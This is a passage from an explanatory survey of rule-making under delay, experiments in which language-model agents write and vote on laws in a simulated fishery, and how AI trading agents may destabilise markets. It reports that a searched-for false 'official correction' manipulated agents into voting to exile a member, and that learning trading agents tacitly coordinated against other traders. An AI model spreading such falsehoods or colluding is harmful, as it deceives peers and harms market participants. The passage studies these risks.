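| d = 0 | 0.63 | Harm stays within 1 unit of normal from period 5 |
| d = 1 | 0.89 | Harm falls to 5.6 below normal in period 8, rises to 2.7 above in period 15, and fades |
| d = 2 | 0.996 | Harm oscillates, and the swings take about 175 periods to halve |
| d = 3 | 1.04 | Harm peaks at 14.6 in period 4, falls to 21.4 below normal in period 13 and reaches 32.6 above in period 24 |

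The rule-maker responds with the same strength in every row except the first. At d = 3, harm is almost back to normal in period 8, but the rule-maker is still reacting to period 4, when harm was at its highest. So it keeps tightening the rule and pushes harm far below normal. A rule this tight would probably also block useful activity. Later the rule-maker reacts to the low figures by loosening the rule just as harm is rising again.

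A weaker response would work better at d = 3. With a strength of 0.2 instead of 0.4, deviations shrink by about 6% a period. A response below 0.1, however, is too weak to offset the 10% growth. Without extra delay, any strength between 0.1 and 1 brings harm back to normal, but at d = 3 the upper limit is only about 0.3. A slow rule-maker therefore has less room for error than a fast one with equally good judgement.

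Delays in economic policy can be long and irregular. *The three lags on monetary policy*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes Milton Friedman's 1959 finding that peaks in the growth of the money supply came about 16 months before peaks in business activity on average, but between 6 and 29 months before them in individual cycles. Stability depends on how long the delay is relative to how quickly the harm grows. A regulator that takes three months to respond may be fast enough for a practice that spreads over years, but much too slow for one that agents copy from each other within a week.

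### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the rule-maker maximises W, whose contents the modeller chooses. Actual rule-makers also want re-election, larger budgets or good jobs afterwards, and an industry may capture them. Herschel Grossman, an economist at Brown University, argued for modelling policymakers' choices like everyone else's, as decisions made for reasons. Karten and colleagues partly do this in their voting experiments by letting workers elect one of their own as planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's taxes. The small group's planners probably served their own interests well, which a model with a benevolent planner could not have represented.

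Monitoring is usually free in the simulations, since the planner sees every income exactly. In practice a tax office has to pay for audits, and agents can make monitoring harder by filing more claims. Suppose an office can afford 1,000 checks a year and charges a fine of 500 units for each false claim it catches. With 10,000 claims, it checks one in ten, so the expected fine for a false claim is 50 units. If agents make filing so easy that the office receives 100,000 claims, the expected fine falls to 5 units, even though the rule hasn't changed. The office would need ten times as many checks or a fine ten times as high to restore the deterrent.

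The leader-follower problem also assumes that the rule-maker keeps its promise. Suppose a city announces that it will not tax new data centres. Once companies have built them, the city could raise money by taxing them anyway, since the buildings cannot move. Companies that foresee this may never build, leaving the city with neither the investment nor the revenue. Companies can foresee the tax without predicting it precisely if they know roughly how the city tends to react when circumstances change.

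Agents that expect a revision can also try to influence it. If a court plans to limit each firm next year to the number of claims it files this year, a firm that needs 80 may file 120 to secure a larger allowance. The court would then be basing its rule on behaviour that the expected rule had caused. Reinforcement learners might learn such tactics if their training covered several revisions and the planner responded to their actions. But one agent among thousands has little influence on a rule based on averages, so the tactic is more of a threat when a few firms file most of the claims, or when many agents run on the same model and all adopt it.

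## Agents that write and vote on their own rules

Most of the simulated tax planners were not part of the economy they taxed. Agents that write their own rules also have to live under them, so each has a personal reason to support or oppose a proposal. GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery run by language-model agents, shows how much this personal interest matters when a proposed law would remove one of the voters.

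### A fishery with a legislature

GovSim-SelfGovern extends GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In GovSim, agents fish in the same lake and can discuss their catches, but they can't bind one another to anything. Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, added binding laws and reported the results in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Each round has five steps:

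1. Each agent decides how many fish to catch.
2. The agents discuss possible rules, and each may propose one law, written as a short program in the Python language.
3. A software checker tries out the law on a copy of the fishery, which is called a dry run. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for instance by creating resources from nothing, its author sees the error and gets up to two chances to fix it.
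4. Voters see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of what it would change immediately. A majority vote enacts it.
5. The law then runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

A law can cap catches, fine any agent that exceeds the cap, move savings between agents, spend money from a common treasury or remove a member, but it cannot change the voting procedure.

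The remaining fish double after each harvest, up to the lake's capacity. If S is the current stock, H the total catch and C' the next round's capacity, the next stock is

```
S' = the smaller of C' and 2 × (S − H)
```

Each agent needs 7 fish a round. It can use savings to make up for a poor catch, but once they run out it starves and leaves the game for good. If five agents start with the lake at its capacity of 56 fish, they take 35 and leave 21, which double to 42. They take another 35 and leave 7, which double to 14, enough for only two agents. Four agents would take 28 and leave 28, which double to 56, so four can fish there indefinitely. Over twelve rounds, the lake can supply at most 364 fish (28 in each of the first eleven rounds and all 56 in the last). Five agents need 420 over that time, and four need 336.

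Rehm tested three settings, all starting with a full lake of 100 fish. In the abundant setting, capacity stays at 100 and the lake can yield 50 fish a round. In the second, capacity falls to 65, and all five agents can survive only if they conserve the early surplus. In the third, called fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56.

### What lawmaking changed

The experiment used eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. In each run, a single model played all five agents. Each model had five runs per condition, so every figure below is a share of 40 runs. Control groups could talk but not make laws. A run counted as a success if the group lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved.

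| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Capacity falls to 56, agents reason at length before acting | not tested | 27.5% |
| Capacity falls to 56, treasury starts with 100 units | not tested | 27.5% |
| Capacity falls to 56, one agent can enact laws alone | not tested | 15.0% |

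Even the improvement with abundance is uncertain. If lawmaking made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm ran six such tests, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a low p-value by chance, and correcting for this raises the p-value to .211. The gains also varied by model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 accounting for four of the nine additional successes and Mistral Small 4 doing worse with laws than without them.

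A group can count as successful even if it has lost most of its members, because exile doesn't count as starvation. The 2.5% success rate under fatal scarcity comes from a single run, in which the agents voted 3–2 for a law removing four of the five members, including the law's author. All three votes in favor came from members the law removed.

Eleven groups succeeded with extended reasoning and eleven with a stocked treasury. All the successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven with a treasury kept all five. At full capacity, the lake yields 7 fish a round fewer than five agents need, so the treasury's 100 units could cover the shortfall for all twelve rounds if the agents passed a law to pay the money out. Among runs that reached the end, groups with extended reasoning had about two members left on average, compared with more than four for groups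 with a treasury.

When one agent could enact laws alone, without a vote, every exile law took effect. The success rate still reached only 15%, which is not statistically distinguishable from 2.5% in this experiment. These single rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the voting groups, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the vote.

### Why removal laws failed

The agents had little trouble thinking of laws that would reduce the group. Across the three settings, they made 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531 of them.

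| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the dry run | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, taking effect only under later conditions | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm calls this a ratification bottleneck, where ratification is the vote that makes a proposal binding. Self-interest partly explains it. Nearly all removal laws identified members by a criterion, such as being the newest, rather than by name, so an agent might learn only from the dry run that its own law would exile it. Under fatal scarcity, agents without extended reasoning voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the dry run showed that others would be exiled, but only 19% when it showed that they themselves would be.

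Agents also tended to vote against removal laws that would spare them. In the ordinary fatal-scarcity runs, they supported these laws only 18% of the time, compared with 6% among agents the laws would exile. Some opposition was sensible, because most of these laws would have removed at least two members at once, although the lake could support four.

Delay may have reduced a group's chance of success. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. But the numbers are small, and groups in good condition may simply have found it easier to act early.

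### What the ballot showed

To find out why deferred removals passed more often, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and asked the models to vote on altered versions. When the stock falls to a set threshold, the law cuts every catch to the minimum and removes any agent that cannot meet its needs. With the threshold above the current stock, the removal happened immediately, and the dry run showed which agent would be removed. With the threshold at 10, the law had no immediate effect, so the dry run showed none. The immediate version received 8.3% of votes and the deferred version 54.7%.

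A follow-up varied the timing and the naming separately. In the deferred version with a name, voters read an extra line naming whoever the law would remove if the stock fell to 10.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing affected support for removal more than naming did. Naming had its largest effect when voters faced their own removal, reducing support for deferred removal from 53.8% to 15.3%. When somebody else faced deferred removal, naming reduced support only from 56.1% to 50.6%.

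Most voters had noticed the danger. In the original replay, two-thirds of those who saw the deferred version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary raised that share to 80%. Support for both versions fell, but the deferred law still won 35.4% of votes, compared with 4.2% for the immediate one. Publishing a law's code is therefore unlikely to remove the advantage the law gains by postponing its harm.

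The two versions differ in substance, although Rehm describes them as the same law. A law that exiles someone only if the stock falls to 10 may never exile anyone. Across the live runs, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 deferred ones. A voter could reasonably reject certain exile today but accept some risk of it in an emergency.

That defence is weaker under fatal scarcity. Exiling one agent immediately would let the other four live on 28 fish a round, while a stock of 10 can feed only one agent. Yet the deferred law, which would probably take effect too late, won 54.7% of votes in this setting, compared with 18.4% for the immediate law.

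The results can be read as evidence for or against meaningful consent. When the ballot named nobody, agents approved a deferred law about equally often whether they or someone else stood to lose, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's point that uncertainty makes agreement easier. But whoever drafts a law could use this uncertainty to pass a removal that voters would reject if they knew who would be removed. A dry run could reduce this risk by testing each law in several possible futures, for example with 40, 20 and 10 fish left, and listing who would have to leave in each.

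Testing a law only under present conditions can also let through one that doesn't work. One group enacted a top-up for poor agents but forgot to deduct the payments from the treasury. The law passed its dry run because no agent was poor enough at the time to receive a payment. Whenever an agent later qualified, the checker reversed the payment.

### How wording changes votes

Another experiment collected 5,760 votes on a single law, which permanently removes a named agent, and varied the note at the top of the ballot. When scarcity was fatal, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without a note. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

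The community note that produced this swing is a full paragraph, although the study's abstract describes it as "a single sentence of framing". The note calls the willingness to enact such removals a virtue and promises that the group's survival will reward individual sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. The same note made little difference when fish were abundant.

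Agents' support for removing another agent fell more when a note described the required procedure than when it warned of harm. Averaged over the three settings, support was 50% without a note. It fell to 39.6% when the note warned that the exiled agent would not survive long, and to 22.5% when the note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. Rehm takes this as a sign that agents give little weight to harming a peer. However, the proposed law met none of the three procedural conditions, so agents that rejected it may just have been following the rule in the note.

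False information had a larger effect in an exploratory test on one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. An automated search looked for messages that would persuade the model to remove a member even though there were enough fish for everyone. The selected message posed as an official correction and falsely claimed that fish were fatally scarce, that the member had agreed to leave and that it would receive support afterwards. Votes for removal rose from 3 in 40 to 37 in 40. The writer of the briefing for such a vote could therefore have more influence than the writer of the law.

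### Rules from votes and rules from a search

Agents may also write worse rules than an outside optimiser would find. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan compared the two methods across three games, each with six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In the first game, two teams gather materials on a grid and can attack or rob each other. In the second, players pay into a common pot, and in the third, they trade goods.

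In the voting groups, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and an amendment needed a simple majority to pass. The optimiser instead tested constitutions in simulation over 30 rounds of search, then imposed the best one unchanged. A stability score combined productivity and survival, with a penalty for conflict, and had a practical maximum of about 0.6. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

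| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Common pot, contributions multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Common pot, contributions multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Common pot, contributions multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The search did clearly better on the grid and in the original common-pot game, but in trading the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on private information about both sides, which no general rule can supply.

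The last common-pot game shows the risk of keeping a rule after conditions change. The optimiser had designed its constitution, which required everyone to contribute all 10 tokens each round, for a pot that multiplied contributions by 1.5. With a multiplier of 0.75, the group lost a quarter of every token it put in, but the rule still required full contributions. The agents earned about half as many tokens as before, though the score hardly changed because it measures wealth relative to what full cooperation would earn. The voting agents could see the new multiplier and adopted rules that suited it better.

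The optimiser also had advantages unrelated to being outside the group. Its instructions included the formula for the score, and it could test ideas before committing to one. The voting agents saw reports of how the game was going, but not the formula, and they voted without debate. A fairer test would give both methods the same information.

Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that none of the 30 voting groups proposed that agents pay to punish one another, whereas the optimiser did. This is limited evidence of reluctance to punish, because the trading game had no punishment action and 29 of the 30 groups adopted some other penalty, such as an automatic deduction. The groups apparently expected the simulation to collect these deductions, but compliance was voluntary. In the common-pot runs, no agent paid to punish another, even under the optimiser's constitution. That constitution's success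 there may be due more to its plain instruction to contribute everything than to punishment.

Who wrote a rule can also affect whether people obey it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites laboratory research in which people complied more with rules they had made than with identical rules imposed by others. The comparison of voting and search cannot show whether this is true of language models, because the two methods produced different rules. An experimenter could test it by giving two groups the same rule and telling only one group that its members had voted for it.

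### Which adopted rules take effect

In many simulated legislatures, the rules that agents pass are never applied. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) adapts Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. Its agents read a legal dilemma about AI, propose rules, argue for them and vote. The agent that proposed the winning rule gets 10 points, but the rule never takes effect, so a rule that is only persuasive earns as many points as one that would also work.

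When ten different models played together, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Agents voted for their own proposals more often in groups that shared a model. Llama 2 did so 87% of the time in such groups, whereas no model in the mixed groups exceeded 44%. Hota and Jokinen attribute such differences to the mix of models, but the shared-model groups also had only five members, compared with ten in the mixed groups. This difference in size fully explains at least one of their findings, that shared-model groups endorse one another more densely (25% of possible links, compared with 11%). If each member casts one vote, five members use 5 of the 20 possible links between them and ten members use 10 of 90, which gives exactly those percentages.

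Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models draft constitutions for a community of AI agents. In each of the 40 assemblies, one model played every delegate, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. All 40 assemblies prohibited "digital slavery", and most protected agents from arbitrary termination and guaranteed them a minimum of computing power. They included protections for humans only when the instructions called for it. No agents operated under these constitutions, so the study shows which legal ideas the models have absorbed, but not whether a society could function with them.

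Agents hold elections in Democracy-in-Silico (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), but Rehm notes that the results have no executable consequences. In Faulkner and colleagues' version of the fishery, which Rehm also mentions, agents elect a leader who can guide the discussion, but every agent still chooses its own catch. In Law in Silico, specialised legislators write the laws, and the agents they govern do not vote on them.

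AgentCity would execute its rules on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Agents would vote on how to divide a project into tasks, with a budget, deadline and quality standard for each. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, would then enforce the result. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal, and 60% must take part in the vote. Each agent ranks all the options, and the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. People settle disputes and write the constitution and the voting procedure, which the agents cannot change.

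Ruan and Zhang also want software to flag agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar, in case they are colluding. This could flag honest agents that agree only because they share a model. Their planned main experiment has 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, and they specified in advance which results would count against the design. For instance, if no agent changed any of the starting rules, they would conclude that agents don't use their legislative power. Rehm says AgentCity has no completed evaluation.

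| System | What agents decide | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim-SelfGovern | Laws written as code | Software runs them every round |
| *Internal vs. External* | Rules in ordinary language | Agents read them, but nothing enforces them |
| NomicLaw | Rules for legal dilemmas | The winner earns points |
| Democracy-in-Silico | Elections | No executable consequence |
| Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies | Clauses of a constitution | Nobody lives under them |
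| AgentCity | Contracts for tasks | The design has a blockchain enforce them |

Some human organisations already connect votes to software in this way. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, typically hold tokens that carry votes, and a successful proposal can move the group's money automatically. Software that controls the digital key to some tokens can vote as easily as a person can, so a DAO would let researchers study agents whose votes affect real money. Voting records are usually public, but researchers can't tell from a blockchain address whether a person or an agent chose how to vote, which is the same problem they face on Moltbook.

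A DAO that gives one vote per token also favours whoever holds the most tokens, much like the trading fee set in proportion to wealth. Giving each agent one vote avoids this, but an owner could then gain votes by registering a thousand agents. AgentCity links every agent to a responsible person and requires a deposit for each agent, which makes this more expensive but not impossible.

### How far the results carry over

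The legislatures in these experiments are small, and their members are often copies of each other. In a group of five, one changed vote can decide the outcome. Group size also mattered in the naming games, so a legislature of 500 agents might behave differently from one of five.

Agents assigned different personalities may not act as independent legislators. Ricaud and Galushko report that some delegates lost their distinct personas or became too agreeable. The choice of model also shaped the constitutions. Freedom of thought and expression took up 50% of the clauses written by Z-AI's model, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS. When one model plays both an idealist and a libertarian, their disagreement may therefore be better evidence of how that model writes the two roles than of how politics works.

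The agents also had nothing outside the game to lose. An exiled agent lost its place in a run of at most twelve rounds, while a person excluded from a fishery could lose a livelihood. Commercial agents would presumably vote as their owners instructed, and such instructions could have a large effect. On Rehm's ballots, agents' acceptance of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note at the top. If an owner tells an agent to protect its place in a market, its vote may be very weak evidence of how the underlying model would behave without that instruction.

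Comparisons between agents and people have given mixed results. According to Ruan and Zhang's summary of Ostrom's laboratory experiments on shared resources, groups achieved 37% of the possible gains when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. Hugo Dante repeated the experiment with language-model agents in 2025. The agents reached 100% with agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only talk. Simulations with such agents might therefore exaggerate how much people need formal laws.

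## Financial markets: agents that trade alike and the rules meant to stop a crash

Trading agents can't vote to change an exchange's rules, as the agents in the simulated fishery did with theirs, but a crash that they cause or deepen can lead a regulator to rewrite them. Such a crash usually starts when many traders see the same signal at once, like a fall in price. Their programs respond with similar sell orders, which push the price down further. The lower price triggers more sell orders, until buyers step in or the exchange halts trading.

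A price falls further when more agents react to the fall in the same way. Suppose that after every 1% fall, each agent using the same rule sells enough to lower the price by another 0.02%. If 25 agents use the rule, their first round of selling adds 0.5%, the next adds 0.25%, and the initial 1% fall eventually grows to 2%. With 45 agents, it grows to 10%. With 50 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the last, so the fall continues until the agents run out of shares or somebody stops it.

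Shared selling rules caused trouble long before language models. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, writes that when the market crashed in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas that triggered sales as prices fell. US exchanges responded to the crash by introducing their first market-wide trading halts the following year.

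### The Flash Crash and the price bands

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. A joint investigation by the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later found that the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

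High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, even though there were few new buyers.

At 2:45 pm, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. Many shares kept falling for a little longer, and the Dow Jones index reached its lowest point about two minutes after the pause, down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Many of the firms that normally quote prices had withdrawn, and some shares sold for a cent. By 3 pm most prices were near their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 pm. This also determined who bore the losses, because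 someone who had sold at 70% below the earlier price got the shares back, while someone who had sold at 50% below did not.

The fund's program may not have been the only cause. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

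The first new rule, introduced within five weeks, paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. But the pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, and a single mistaken trade could set it off. In April 2013, exchanges began replacing it with price bands, under a plan called Limit Up–Limit Down. For most large companies, the bands block trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The threshold for the first market-wide halt is also lower now, at a fall of 7% instead of 10%.

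The bands also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, they triggered almost 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Trading in some of those shares was paused too, so traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. The exchanges then changed how trading resumes after a pause.

Traders can also react to a halt before it happens. If agents expect trading to stop at a 7% fall, those that want to sell have a reason to do so at 5% or 6%. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and an early close at 7%. The market closed early on 4 January, and on 7 January it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Many observers blamed a rush to sell before the halt, though investors were also worried about the economy and the currency.

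### Agents that run for the exit

The programs in the Flash Crash mostly followed strategies that people had written. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested whether agents that learn or reason would also rush to sell. Their experiment used a mutual fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could choose whether to redeem their share immediately for 1 unit or stay. The payoff from staying was

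```
2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)
```

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who redeem. The fund has to sell 1.25 units of assets to pay out 1, so every redemption reduces what the remaining investors get. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, 1 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both equilibria. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77.

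One group of agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. When payoffs were certain, these agents all redeemed when θ was below 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was above. An investor who expected every other investor to decide by coin toss would switch at the same point.

The other group consisted of 30 copies of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with identical instructions. They also made the right choice when θ was very low or very high, but in between some redeemed and others stayed. Their written reasoning shows that they chose differently because some expected the rest to cooperate, some expected the rest to leave, and some assumed that both were equally likely. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these expectations, and tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to change which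 one the model adopted.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund's investments succeeded with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, with the average payoff unchanged. The language-model agents behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents redeemed far more, even at values of θ where staying invested was better whatever the others did.

### Why one bad experience lasts

This bias is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, a Q-learning agent updates its estimate for the action it took:

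```
new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff
```

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.6. If an agent has learned this average, one default lowers its estimate to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the agent then redeems and stops learning what staying would pay. A run of five defaults begins about once in 3,000 attempts, but training lasts 500,000 rounds, so such a run is likely to occur.

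An agent that overestimates the value of staying will discover its error because it keeps staying, but one that underestimates it can discover the error only by experimenting. Agents experiment in every round at the start of training but in fewer than one in 100 by the end. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff for those that remain.

Further tests support this explanation. The point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2 when investors who stayed got back 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, with the average payoff unchanged. Slower learning delayed the rush but did not remove its cause. The experiment may still exaggerate the danger, because its agents learn only from their own payoffs. An investor who leaves a real fund can usually look up what it paid those who stayed, and a trading program could learn from that record.

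The language-model agents became more predictable when each received a slightly different, noisy reading of θ. They all then reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their choices differed only because their readings did. Summarising the work in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest that private information might remedy the lack of coordination. Some wasteful redemptions would remain, because in theory investors redeem when θ is below about 0.57, although as a group they do better by staying whenever it is above 0.5. The experiments used copies of only one language model, each of which decided once, and did not mix the two types of agent.

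### Coordination that pays

Q-learning agents can also coordinate to their own advantage. Anand and colleagues contrast their result with a simulation by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which speculators had private information about an asset's value. A speculator that buys heavily on good news drives up the price and reveals what it knows. If all the speculators buy less, each makes more profit, although each could gain in the short run by buying a little more than the others. The agents learned to buy less without communicating, just as pricing agents for consumer goods sometimes learn to coordinate.

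Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. In one, the agents trade aggressively for a while whenever the price suggests that one of them has stopped holding back, which makes it unprofitable to do so. In the other, chance losses teach each agent to avoid aggressive trading, much as defaults taught the fund's investors to leave. The same kind of learning error helps the speculators but harms the investors. The speculators' extra profit comes at the expense of other traders, and their behavior makes prices less informative about what the asset is worth. A regulator looking for threats or retaliation would find none in the second case, because the agents' shared bias is enough to keep them from trading aggressively.

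### Bubbles among language-model traders

Agents that reason in words can also push prices too high. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran simulated markets with 14 language models, adapting a design economists have used since the 1980s to study bubbles among people. In most of the markets, 20 copies of one model traded a single stock for 20 rounds. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per round, and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. With an average dividend of 0.7, a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 in every round, because the experimenters bought back all shares at a fixed price at the end.

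A trader who pays 20 for a share gives up 1 unit of interest per round and receives an average dividend of 0.7. The purchase makes sense only if the price will rise by at least 0.3 a round, which requires somebody else to pay more. During bubbles, the agents' written plans included buying because the price was rising and trying to sell before it fell.

The agents based their forecasts heavily on recent price changes, as human investors do. They also tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen. But they acted on their forecasts more consistently than people, who often say they expect prices to rise but don't change their investments. This could make a shared error more dangerous, since less inertia would slow the response. Kohli cites earlier research by Chen and colleagues in which language models extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people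 did.

Ouyang and Sui made the bubbles smaller with instructions that discouraged particular biases, and larger with instructions that encouraged them. This is good evidence that the agents' reasoning affected prices. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions that discourage biases, which they call "cognitive guardrails". However, a trader can make money by joining a bubble early and selling before it bursts, so firms would have a reason to weaken the guardrails, and a regulator would need access to their private instructions to notice.

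Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding, where traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd. The models relied more on their own information than people had, but instructions that pushed them to maximise profit could still lead them to herd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if agents defer more to the crowd when their own evidence is weak, a market-wide shock can make them act alike even though they run on different models. More variety among models would therefore not solve the problem. The paper proposes separating agents into groups that don't see the same environment, or designing them so that they don't defer more under stress.

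### A model of similar signals

Two models from 2026 estimate what similar agents could do to a whole market. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine similarity with performative feedback, in which a price changes the value that it is supposed to measure. For example, a low share price can make it more expensive for a company to borrow, which makes the company worth less. Their central formula is

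```
r = φρβ / λ        losses are multiplied by 1 / (1 − r)
```

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, β is the strength of the feedback from price to value, and λ is the price impact of an order. The multiplier adds up the successive rounds of a fall, as in the example where the selling rule turned a 1% fall into 2%. With r = 0.35, a 1% fall becomes 1.54%.

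Meng and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, r grows faster than adoption, and that similar signals alone do not multiply losses if β is zero. Their explanation for the first result is questionable. They attribute it to adoption eroding market depth, which is a market's ability to absorb orders without large price changes. But λ falls in their model, and they define λ as the inverse of depth, so the market should absorb orders better. Since r rises as λ falls, the feedback in their model is stronger in what would normally count as a deeper market.

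Meng and Chen estimate from US data that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28. This puts r between 0.15 and 0.35 and makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. β is the weakest estimate because it is based on how long gaps last between a share's price and its estimated value, and they acknowledge that ordinary learning by investors could also explain such gaps.

Meng and Chen also analysed the quarterly holdings that large US investment managers must report. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in late 2016–2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Their checks for other causes, such as index funds, support a link with AI, but they measured AI adoption only indirectly. Quarterly data also cannot show whether managers sell in the same minute. Their figures for price movements within a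 crash come from the model.

### A model of automated advice

Kohli models AI agents that manage savings for individual clients. Each agent assesses 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The model uses 33 years of actual share returns and estimates of how many customers each AI provider has.

Kohli proves that adding clients adds little independent judgement. If one provider serves about 80% of users, as in the consumer chatbot market, millions of clients provide only as much independent judgement as about two independent investors. Splitting users evenly among a very large number of providers would raise this to only 3.5, because different models tend to agree. These figures depend on estimates and assumptions about how similar the models are and how far each agent adapts to its client.

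In the simulations, though, the large falls came from the agents' risk checks, not their shared views. Shared views crowd agents into particular shares but change the index little, because an agent usually buys one share by selling another. By contrast, if a client's portfolio has a volatility target of 12% and measured volatility rises to 18%, the risk check makes the agent cut the client's risky holdings by a third. If every agent uses the same measure, they all sell at once, which raises volatility further. Extreme losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly, on staggered dates.

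If agents had managed 10% of the market during the 2020 crash, they would have deepened the fall by an estimated 8.6 percentage points, according to a simulated replay. The finding that views matter little may depend on the set-up, because Kohli's agents make only small adjustments to a standard portfolio. If they advised clients to leave the stock market altogether, shared views could cause a general fall.

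### Which safeguards worked in simulation

Meng and Chen tested safeguards in a simulation of 500 institutions over about 20 years, and Kohli tested others on the advice model.

| Safeguard | Model | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions give AI at most 70% of the weight in decisions | Meng and Chen | Volatility falls by 26%, and extreme losses improve |
| Limit on the correlation between AI signals | Meng and Chen | Modest improvement |
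| Speed limits on some traders | Meng and Chen | Extreme losses get worse |
| More AI providers | Kohli | Extreme losses change by +0.2% |
| Random variation in agents' views | Kohli | Backfires |
| Varied risk settings, slower execution and a brake on agents' trading, together | Kohli | Extreme losses fall by 63% |

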